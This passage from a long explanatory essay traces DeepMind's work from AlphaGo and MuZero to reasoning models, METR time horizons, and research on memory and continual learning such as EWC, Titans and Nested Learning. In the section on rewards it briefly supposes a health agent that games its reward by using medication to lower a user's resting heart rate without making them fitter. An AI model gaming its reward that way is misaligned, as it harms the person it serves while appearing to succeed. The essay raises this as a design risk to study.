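The rare move now has the highest score, so the search tries it for the first time. The move's bonus then halves to 0.025. If the evaluation is poor, say −0.1, the score drops to −0.075 and the search won't return to the move for a very long time. If the evaluation is 0.2, the score rises to 0.225 and the next run tries the move again. The move would have to keep a high average for about another 8,000 runs to become the most visited. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* similarly infers that the real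 move 37 must have had a very high value to make up for its low probability.

Lee said this move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was merely a machine. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But a search that spends little time on unlikely moves can also miss them. In the fourth game Lee played a move that also had a probability of 1 in 10,000 according to AlphaGo's data, and he won.

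### Removing the human games and then the rules

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learnt without any human games. It started with random moves and had one network for both policy and value. The training works because search improves on the network's first impression. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search spends 60% of its visits there, training raises the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from better probabilities. For each position, training reduces this loss:

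- loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's probabilities, π. A small third term penalizes large parameters.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also tested the fully trained program without search, its method of looking ahead. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, fell from 5,185 to 3,055, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game.

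In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. They gave their program, AlphaZero, only the rules of each game. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the practice games. Chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

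AlphaZero still needed the rules to search, because it used them to determine the position after each imagined move, the legal replies and whether the game had ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaced this knowledge with a learned model. One part of the network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the reward and a new list. A third estimates the value and the best next actions from any such list. The search can therefore run entirely on these lists.

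MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and good actions, so in an Atari game it can ignore a flashing background that does not affect the score. MuZero still depended partly on the rules, since it was given the legal moves for the real position and learnt from games played under the real rules.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human tester's. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 runs per move, and the trained agent played well even without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that search helped less because MuZero's model of the Atari games was less accurate than its model of Go. MuZero still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because, like the Atari agent of 2015, it never found a reward to learn from.

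MuZero was close to what Hassabis had wanted from neuroscience in 2010, an agent that learns how its world works and plans by imagining what its actions would do. But it did this in games that have a clear score and can be restarted quickly. David Silver and Richard Sutton concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents of this kind never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. Both have a stake in the method, since Silver led the work on AlphaGo and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

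### Legg's claim about search

In 2023 Patel asked Legg whether language models also needed search. Legg said that current models were "mimicking the data". They could blend familiar things, such as Harry Potter and a Kanye West rap, but real creativity meant searching through many possibilities for hidden gems. His example was AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo had identified an unlikely move and then learnt through search that it was good, rather than finding it in the human games it learnt from. He didn't expect systems to "truly step beyond their training data" without powerful search.

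Legg's account of move 37 leaves out AlphaGo's value network, which learnt to evaluate positions from millions of games AlphaGo played against itself. Search let AlphaGo consider the move, but it could rate the move highly partly because of this network. Legg's example is therefore better evidence for combining search with reinforcement learning than for search alone.

A model trained by imitation can also play better than any of the people it imitates. In 2024 researchers led by Edwin Zhang at Harvard trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. It reached a rating of about 1,500 when it always chose its most probable move. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common choice is often better than any one player's. But the model still chose moves that weak players tended to make, whereas Legg was talking about moves that hardly anyone would make.

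### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, a skill OpenAI improved with reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published theirs in January 2025.

DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a language model that had learnt only to predict text. For each mathematics or programming question, the model wrote a group of answers. A program checked whether the final result was right, or whether the code passed its tests, and gave a reward. The method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

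- advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes every step in the right answers more likely. On AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the share of correct answers rose from about 16% to over 70%. The chains also became longer, and the model began to check its work and change its approach, although nobody had given it examples of this.

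It is unclear how far reinforcement learning takes a language model beyond what it could already do. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each question, but the original models solved more questions when given hundreds of attempts. Yue's team concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that models trained for longer solved some problems that the original model never solved.

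Yue's result is less damaging to reinforcement learning than it first seems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but a checker is needed to identify the correct attempt. AlphaGo's policy network also gave Move 37 a small probability. In both cases the model already gave the good option some probability, but something other than imitation had to show that it was worth choosing.

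More recent models have produced stronger evidence of going beyond their training data. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. New theorems can't be copies of human ones, so if these hold up, Legg's charge of mimicry no longer applies to the best systems. But the theorems alone don't show how much search the model needed to find them.

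### Proofs, competitions and programs

Google DeepMind has also combined language models with its older methods. The table compares three of its systems with R1-Zero.

| System | What it searches | What supplies the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Steps of a formal proof | Lean, a program that checks proofs | Solved 3 of the 6 problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
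| R1-Zero, January 2025 | Chains of reasoning in text | A check of the final answer | Raised its AIME score from about 16% to over 70% |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Computer programs | Code that runs and scores each program | Found a new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices |
| Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | Several lines of reasoning in parallel | Rewards during training; no proof checker in the competition | Solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 Olympiad |

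AlphaProof is the closest to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them line by line. Its network suggests steps, such as proof by induction, and estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion. One step can leave several statements to prove, as induction leaves two. The search tree therefore has to distinguish between alternative steps, of which one is enough, and sub-goals, all of which AlphaProof must prove.

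Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through practice. It solved three problems, including the hardest, which only 5 of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together the two systems reached silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. But people had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total.

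Deep Think read the questions and wrote its proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, and it scored high enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score that summer. Hassabis calls Deep Think's approach "inspired by AlphaGo". Google has said that it follows lines of thought in parallel and then combines them, which could mean anything from a tree search to a comparison of several complete answers.

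AlphaEvolve offers the clearest example of a result that was not in the training data. Gemini models generate changes to a program, separate code runs and scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps good versions as starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve uses the scores to select programs but not to change the language models' parameters, so this is search without reinforcement learning of the models.

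AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The saving adds up for larger matrices because a program can apply the method repeatedly to their blocks, so the number of multiplications for an n × n matrix grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's own move 37. It supports Legg's claim well, since the language models supplied plausible ideas and a search with an outside test found one that was new.

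### Does a chain of reasoning count as search?

In an explicit tree search, a program outside the network records the alternatives, chooses which to explore next and can always return to an earlier one. A reasoning model usually writes one long text. It can try an approach, reach a contradiction and start again, but it has to track the alternatives within that text, and no rule ensures that it returns to a promising idea from ten pages earlier.

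DeepSeek tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and reported that it did not work well. A Go program chooses among about 250 moves, but a language model chooses each token from more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, which tended to trap the search in poor solutions, and it had trouble training a value network to evaluate half-finished reasoning. Moonshot got results similar to o1's without a tree search or a value network. AlphaProof avoids much of this difficulty because Lean rejects invalid steps at once and shows exactly what is left to prove.

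Whether Legg was right therefore depends on what he meant by search. If he meant a tree search like AlphaGo's, models such as R1-Zero show that much progress was possible without it. If he meant any process that generates possibilities and tests them, his claim has held up well. The same interview gives some support to the second reading, because Legg told Patel that a model should reason step by step, list its options and predict what would follow from each, rather than blurt out its first answer. This fairly describes what reasoning models began to do a year later, but it is so broad that nearly any successful method would have fitted it.

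Hassabis also treats the two as closely related. On Google DeepMind's podcast at the end of 2025, he compared current models to AlphaGo, because both start from human knowledge. He said that the "search or thinking on top" was still at an early stage and that models did not yet use their thinking time reliably. He said a system like AlphaZero, which discovers knowledge for itself, would come later. He also told CMSWire that some of DeepMind's most important work combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods AlphaGo used.

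### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself works, which is often much less.

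The first four values in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March 2026, a correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
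| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the last that METR's tasks support reasonably well, but it is still rough. METR first estimated it at 14.5 hours, with a 95% range of 6 to 98 hours.

The best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but it has few that would take a person more than a day or two. One or two extra successes on these long tasks can move the estimate by hours. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June 2026 it described its result for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

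Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. That would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour and a half. METR's estimate was much lower, so length can't be the only thing that made tasks hard for Opus 4.5. It must have failed some short tasks for other reasons and succeeded at some very long ones.

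The 80% horizon has been growing quickly too. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put its doubling time at 4.2 months.

### What long tasks show about planning

MuZero's short planning horizon in Atari games shows why Hassabis and his co-authors strongly emphasized hierarchical planning in 2017. MuZero ran 50 simulations for each decision, and each simulation added at most one step to the search tree, so it could plan at most 50 actions ahead. It repeated each action for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so 50 actions last a little over three seconds. An agent that has to reach a key on the other side of a building needs to plan in larger units, such as climbing down the ladder and then crossing the room.

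METR's results show that agents can now keep working towards a goal through many steps. An agent that completes a programming task that would take a person 12 hours very probably divides it into parts, and many coding agents write a list of steps and tick them off. But the time a person needs for a task doesn't measure how much planning it requires. Correcting 200 similar errors might take someone a day but require little foresight, because each message from the computer points to the next error. Designing a database might also take a day, but it requires much more foresight because a bad decision in the morning might cause no trouble until evening.

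A more direct test is to give a model a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and ask for a complete plan. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave several language models this test, using new problems from planning competitions. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved fewer when the researchers replaced meaningful names with random symbols, so it was relying partly on what the words suggested. These results are good evidence that a reasoning model can plan, at least in worlds where it knows every rule and nothing unexpected happens. They don't show whether the model first forms a rough plan and then fills in the details.

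AlphaProof divides its goals into sub-goals with help from Lean, which computes what remains to be proved after each step. An agent that has to organise a year of laboratory work has no equivalent tool.

### Two readings of the return

Silver and Sutton see the return of reinforcement learning as the beginning of an "era of experience". They argue that human data can make a system competent at most things but can't take it far past human knowledge, and that developers have nearly used up the best data. Future agents should learn over years from the results of their actions. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and adjust its advice. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find ways of thinking that are more efficient than human language. They point out that a model trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might have explained physics by appeal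 to God, and that it could have found a better explanation only through experiments.

On this reading, DeepMind's plan was right, and language models interrupted it for a few years. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* calls reinforcement learning the technology behind both AlphaGo and the new reasoning models. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He expects AGI to need Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. He was writing on the company's website for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, so he was bound to stress the connection.

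The other reading is that reinforcement learning is a finishing step that works only because a language model came first. R1-Zero's starting model already got about 16% of the AIME questions right, so a group of 16 answers usually contained two or three good ones. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, the same problem as in Montezuma's Revenge. A network picking tokens at random would have less than one chance in 10²⁵ of producing a particular five-token answer.

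DeepSeek's results with a smaller model support the same conclusion. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and about 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate answers from the full-sized R1. Reinforcement learning was much more effective in the larger model, which was more capable to begin with, and imitation was then the better way to transfer the gains to the smaller one.

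"Finishing step" does understate how much developers now spend on reinforcement learning. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much computation for this stage of Grok 4 as for the text prediction that came before it. AlphaGo also began by imitating people, and AlphaGo Zero later showed that this was unnecessary. Language models might turn out not to need it either. But a game of Go between random players still ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from at the start. Most problems people care about do not reward random behaviour. The founders were right that agents would have to learn from reward, but the evidence so far favours the second reading on what made this possible outside games.

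Sutton is unconvinced that language models have got very far. At a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed a video of an infant examining toys and argued that these models still can't create new knowledge from experience as the child does. Silver has left DeepMind to test the idea in his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, puts the company's first round of investment at around a billion dollars, which shows how seriously investors take him but isn't evidence that he is right.

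Rewards will be harder to supply than they were in games. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could set a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate and steps walked into a reward. The user's feedback would correct the network when it rewarded the wrong thing. This might work for fitness, but the feedback would have to catch mistakes such as an agent using medication to lower someone's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Learning would also be slow, because a health assistant has to wait months to find out whether its advice worked. AlphaProof could practise on 100 million proofs because Lean checks each one quickly.

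## Memory and learning after training

An agent that learns from months of experience, like Silver and Sutton's health assistant, needs somewhere to keep what it learns, which language models mostly lack. Their developers fix the parameters before release, and whatever a user tells a model afterwards is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it as text. The brain has a system for this, which Hassabis studied for his doctorate. DeepMind spent several years trying to build a substitute.

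### A fast learner and a slow one

Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain learns at two speeds. The hippocampus can store a particular event after a single experience, while the cortex changes its connections only slightly each time and gradually picks up general patterns. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, used the theory to explain why damage to the hippocampus destroys recent memories but spares old ones. They proposed that the hippocampus holds a new memory first and repeatedly reactivates it in the cortex. Old memories survive the damage because the cortex has already learnt them.

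Hassabis helped to update the theory at DeepMind. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. That person should avoid the place from then on, without needing to meet the lion again. A system that learns slowly can't do this, but slow learning is useful for two reasons. Each experience is only one sample of the world, so small changes give a better average. In a network with many layers, the best value for one connection also depends on all the others, so the early signals about how to change it are weak and noisy.

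The hippocampus keeps memories apart by giving even similar events very different patterns of activity. Seeing the same watering hole reactivates part of a pattern, which then reactivates the rest, including the memory of the lion. But the hippocampus largely ignores what events have in common, and it has limited space. An animal therefore needs both systems and a way to move knowledge between them.

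The best evidence for that transfer comes from resting rats. Cells in their hippocampus fire in the same order as during a recent run through a maze, but about 20 times faster, and the cortex shows related activity. When researchers disrupted these bursts of firing, the rats' memories consolidated less well. Kumaran and colleagues softened the original theory because later experiments showed that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge.

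### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a tiny network rates how dangerous an animal is by adding up one weight for each of its features. A zebra has four legs and stripes, and a lion has four legs and fangs. All the weights start at 0, so the network correctly rates the zebra at 0. It then has to learn from one encounter that the lion should be rated 1. The standard learning rule divides the change equally between the lion's two features.

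| Stage | Four legs | Stripes | Fangs | Zebra's rating | Lion's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one large change for the lion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After practice on both animals | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The network now rates the zebra at 0.5 because the two animals share a weight, even though it has learnt nothing new about zebras. If it trains repeatedly on the zebra and then the lion, the error in the zebra's rating falls to a quarter of its previous size in each round, and the weights settle at values that work for both animals.

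In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem, which researchers now call catastrophic forgetting, in a network that learnt pairs of words. People who learn pairs such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then a second list that pairs "locomotive" with "banana", forget roughly half of the first list. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of it before it had learnt the second. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes the same risk in a model of speech recognition, where rapidly teaching a trained network one new word overwrites others that depend on the same connections.

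Developers of language models avoid most of this forgetting by shuffling the training text so that examples of every subject keep returning, as in the zebra-and-lion practice but on a much larger scale. But a model that changed its parameters after each conversation would train only on the new material, without the older examples mixed in.

### Experience replay

DeepMind's first substitute for the hippocampus was the experience replay in its 2015 Atari agent. Kumaran told Research & Development World that the agent's store of recent play was a "memory buffer akin to the hippocampus".

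The buffer copied only part of what the hippocampus does. It helped to train the network, but the agent couldn't use it to recall a particular event while choosing a move. And it prevented forgetting only within one game. When DeepMind later trained such an agent on ten games in turn, the agent never played more than one well at a time. Replaying experience from every old game could have avoided this, but the buffer would have had to grow with each new game.

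Researchers have used a simple form of replay to train language models. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training existing models, with up to 10 billion parameters, on new text. When the new text was English, mixing in about 5% old text was enough to nearly match a model trained from scratch on everything. For German they used 25%. This saves developers a lot of computation, but they still have to keep the old text and decide when to train. It doesn't help a model learn while someone is using it.

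### The differentiable neural computer

In October 2016 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis, presented the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory that it could write to and read from. The memory was a table of numbers. To look something up, the network produced a list of numbers called a key. The program compared the key with every row and returned an average of the rows, weighted toward the closest matches. The researchers called the system *differentiable* because a small change in the key produced a small change in the answer, which allowed ordinary training to teach the network what to store and how to find it.

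Kumaran and colleagues compared the lookup in an earlier version, the Neural Turing Machine, to the way the hippocampus recalls a whole memory from part of it. They also described a related system that could use the result of one lookup in the next. To answer "Where is the milk?", it first finds "Joe left the milk", then uses that sentence to find "Joe travelled to the office".

After training on random networks of connected points, the differentiable neural computer could answer questions about routes on the London Underground from a list of the connections. It reached 98.8% accuracy on the final stage of one route-following task, while a conventional network with no external memory reached only 37% on the first and easiest stage.

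The differentiable neural computer's design became a disadvantage the next year, when the transformer appeared. The older network had to finish each step of reading and writing before it began the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips much better. Attention also looks up earlier tokens much as the older network read from its memory. The transformer doesn't have to learn what to write, because it keeps an entry for every token until the context ends.

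Language models therefore look up information by content, but they have no separate table that the network can edit. In DeepMind's experiments, the program cleared that table before each new problem, so it held no lasting memory and was closer to a notepad for one task than to a hippocampus.

### Elastic weight consolidation

DeepMind's third method was meant to protect the slow learner directly. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) starts from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. If experimenters shrink those synapses, the mouse loses the skill.

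Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) similarly makes a network's most important parameters harder to change. Suppose a network has learnt task A and starts on task B. It then minimises this loss:

- L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The first term, L_B, is the error on the new task. In the second, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The squared difference penalises the network for moving a parameter away from its old value, much as a stretched spring pulls back. Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness. It is a statistical quantity called Fisher information, and it estimates how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to that parameter. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

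For example, suppose two parameters each equal 2 after training on task A. Task B's loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), so training on task B alone would move both to 0. Let λ be 1, with an importance of 9 for the first parameter and 0.25 for the second. The combined loss is then lowest when the first is 1.8 and the second is 0.4. The important parameter has hardly moved, while the other has mostly adapted to the new task.

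Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network quickly lost its ability to do earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved that ability but left the network unable to learn new tasks properly. With EWC, the network retained the earlier tasks and learned new ones well.

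In the harder test, an agent learnt ten Atari games in turn and returned to each several times. A score of 10 meant at least human level on every game. Without EWC the score stayed below 1, and with it the agent learnt several games. But it still did worse than ten separate networks, even though it had help from a replay buffer for each game, a few parameters specific to each game, and a module that worked out which game it was playing. The researchers also found signs that EWC treated some important parameters as unimportant.

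EWC has not moved far beyond such tests. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review, described EWC as promising but its broader use as unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again using altered handwritten digits. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

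Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) fits language models poorly. It requires clear boundaries between tasks, but conversations change subject all the time. The "old task" would be everything the model learnt from trillions of tokens, and EWC would have to estimate each parameter's importance to all of it. It would also triple the storage, because it keeps an old value and an importance estimate for every parameter. Above all, EWC protects old knowledge but has no fast way to record a new event.

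### Legg's missing middle

In 2023 Legg told Patel that language models learn at two speeds and lack the one in between. A model can use anything in its context window immediately, which he compared to working memory. Its weights change slowly over trillions of tokens, like the synapses of the cortex. People also have episodic memory, which lets them remember someone's name the day after hearing it. Legg said models "don't really have that kind of thing" and that developers were lengthening context windows to compensate.

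He expected the solution to be "architectural". Storing specific facts quickly and learning general patterns over a lifetime are different optimisation problems, so it makes sense for the brain to have separate mechanisms for them. He thought a single system might conceivably do both, though. He saw relatively clear ways to address the gap and didn't regard it as a fundamental limitation.

This applies complementary learning systems theory to transformers, and it describes them well. But the theory requires only a fast store, which can be outside the network, and a way to teach the slow learner from it. A file on a disk can hold a name overnight, so Legg's example doesn't by itself show that the architecture has to change.

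### Long contexts, retrieval and notes

The rival view is that a model doesn't need episodic memory if it can fit enough text in its context window. In 2020, GPT-3 could use 2,048 tokens at once. By early 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered models with windows of about a million tokens. That is nearly a month of what an ordinary person hears and reads, at 30,000 words a day. Dario Amodei argued in February 2026 that a million tokens could hold days of human learning, and that AI might not need a separate form of continual learning.

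Storage is one difficulty. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 keeps about a third of a megabyte of intermediate results for each token in its context. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of four H100 chips, although the text itself fits in four megabytes. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention also grows with the square of the context length.

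Models also use long contexts less accurately than short ones. In the simplest test, a model has to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text, which it can often do by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removed most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, so the model had to connect, say, a landmark with its city. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, among the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

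Newer models do better on a test called MRCR. In its hardest version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. The companies that make the models reported these scores themselves.

| Model | Date | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Up to 128,000 tokens | 77.0% |
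| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 million tokens | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1 million tokens | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million tokens | 76% |

Anthropic's score at a million tokens quadrupled between two of its models, so it looks like better training can largely correct the weakness. But even a perfect context window fills up, and its contents are lost when the session ends.

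Retrieval gets round the limit by storing documents outside the model. When a question arrives, a search program finds the most similar passages and adds them to the context. Agents can also write their own notes and read them later. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that combining a tool for keeping such notes with automatic removal of old material from the context raised an agent's performance on an internal search test by 39%. Removal alone raised it by 29%, so the notes accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

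An assistant can already pass Legg's test of remembering a name by saving a note such as "the user's daughter is called Maya" and reading it the next day. In 2024, the StreamBench benchmark tested whether agents could also improve with practice. Agents answered a series of problems and received feedback after each on whether they were right. Those that saved their correct answers and looked up similar ones later did better, although their parameters never changed.

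Skills are harder to convey through notes. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that nobody could teach the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, because a player has to improve through practice. Written instructions suit much office work better, since companies already train people partly with manuals. But experienced employees also know many things that aren't in the manual, and a model that relies on notes has to work out again each day how to apply those notes.

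### Titans

Google Research, a separate group from DeepMind, has tried to put the missing memory inside the network. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) combine ordinary attention over a short stretch of text with a small second network that keeps learning while the model reads. They call the attention short-term memory and the second network long-term memory.

The second network, M, learns associations. From each token the model calculates a key k and a value v, and M should produce v when it receives k. The error is ‖M(k) − v‖², and its gradient shows how to change M to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", because it is large when the token doesn't fit what M has already stored. The update has two parts:

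- S_new = η S_old − θ × gradient
- M_new = (1 − α) M_old + S_new

Here θ sets how strongly the current surprise counts, η sets how much of the previous surprise carries over, and α sets how much of M to discard. The model adjusts all three as it reads. Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0 and should turn a key of 1 into a value of 1. With θ at 0.25 and the other two at 0, the first update raises M to 0.5. If the same token comes again, the surprise is half as large and M rises by only 0.25, to 0.75, so material changes the memory less as it becomes more familiar.

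Behrouz and colleagues justify the carried-over surprise by analogy with people, who remember both a shocking moment and what follows it. The formula doesn't fully match this analogy, because the carried-over part comes from the gradients of earlier tokens. It mainly strengthens what the model was already storing and adds little about the unsurprising tokens that follow.

Google's researchers trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters and reported that Titans beat other efficient designs and could handle more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an outside attempt to rebuild the model, found the results hard to reproduce because Google had released no code and had left several design choices unclear. In the rebuilt version, the memory component consistently improved on attention alone, but the whole model didn't always beat established alternatives.

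Titans does not fill Legg's gap either. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, says that once the memory is cleared, nothing learned typically carries over to a new, independent context. Titans needs less computation to use a very long text, but a user who returned the next day would usually have to start again.

### Nested Learning

A second Google project addressed this directly. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Henry Molaison, the most famous such patient, got better over three days at tracing a star in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. A deployed language model with fixed parameters can't learn even in that way, so the comparison understates its limits.

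In a transformer, attention takes in every new token, but the blocks that store most of the model's knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace each of these blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One might update every 500 tokens, the next every 2,000 and the slowest every 8,000. Each block adds up the gradients from the tokens since its last update and applies them all at once. If a fast block loses information, a slower one may still have it, and in some versions the slower blocks can help restore it. Their full model, Hope, combines this chain with an improved version of Titans.

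In the most relevant experiment, models learnt to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. When an ordinary model received the languages one after the other, its performance fell sharply, almost to its level without the material. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what the ordinary model achieved when it learnt each language separately. In another test, models learnt to sort customers' questions into categories that arrived in stages. Hope did better than EWC and better than putting examples in the context. For that test, the researchers adapted existing Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

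They also trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size it averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a transformer. But its compressed memory was much worse at exact recall. On a test of finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8%, so on this task the new memory blocks worked alongside attention but were a poor replacement for it.

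Hope's most striking result is on BABILong, a test in which models answer questions by combining facts scattered through very long texts. Large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Hope kept working at 10 million. The comparison favours Hope because the researchers had trained it on the task, but not the large models. They acknowledge that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without this training. The large models were also old by the end of 2025.

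### Changing the parameters safely

Other researchers have tried to write new facts into a model's parameters without damaging the knowledge already stored there. SEAL, from MIT in 2025, lets a model rewrite a new passage as training examples and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewards rewrites that help the model answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But the model still forgot earlier passages as it learnt new ones.

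In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues reported a promising way to reduce how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They gave a model a large set of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach it a fact, they changed only the slots that were used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model had learnt a set of new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts. The method resembles the way the hippocampus gives separate events separate patterns, although it chooses the slots using a statistic from search engines.

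| Approach | Largest model in the tests described here | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Leading commercial models | Nothing |
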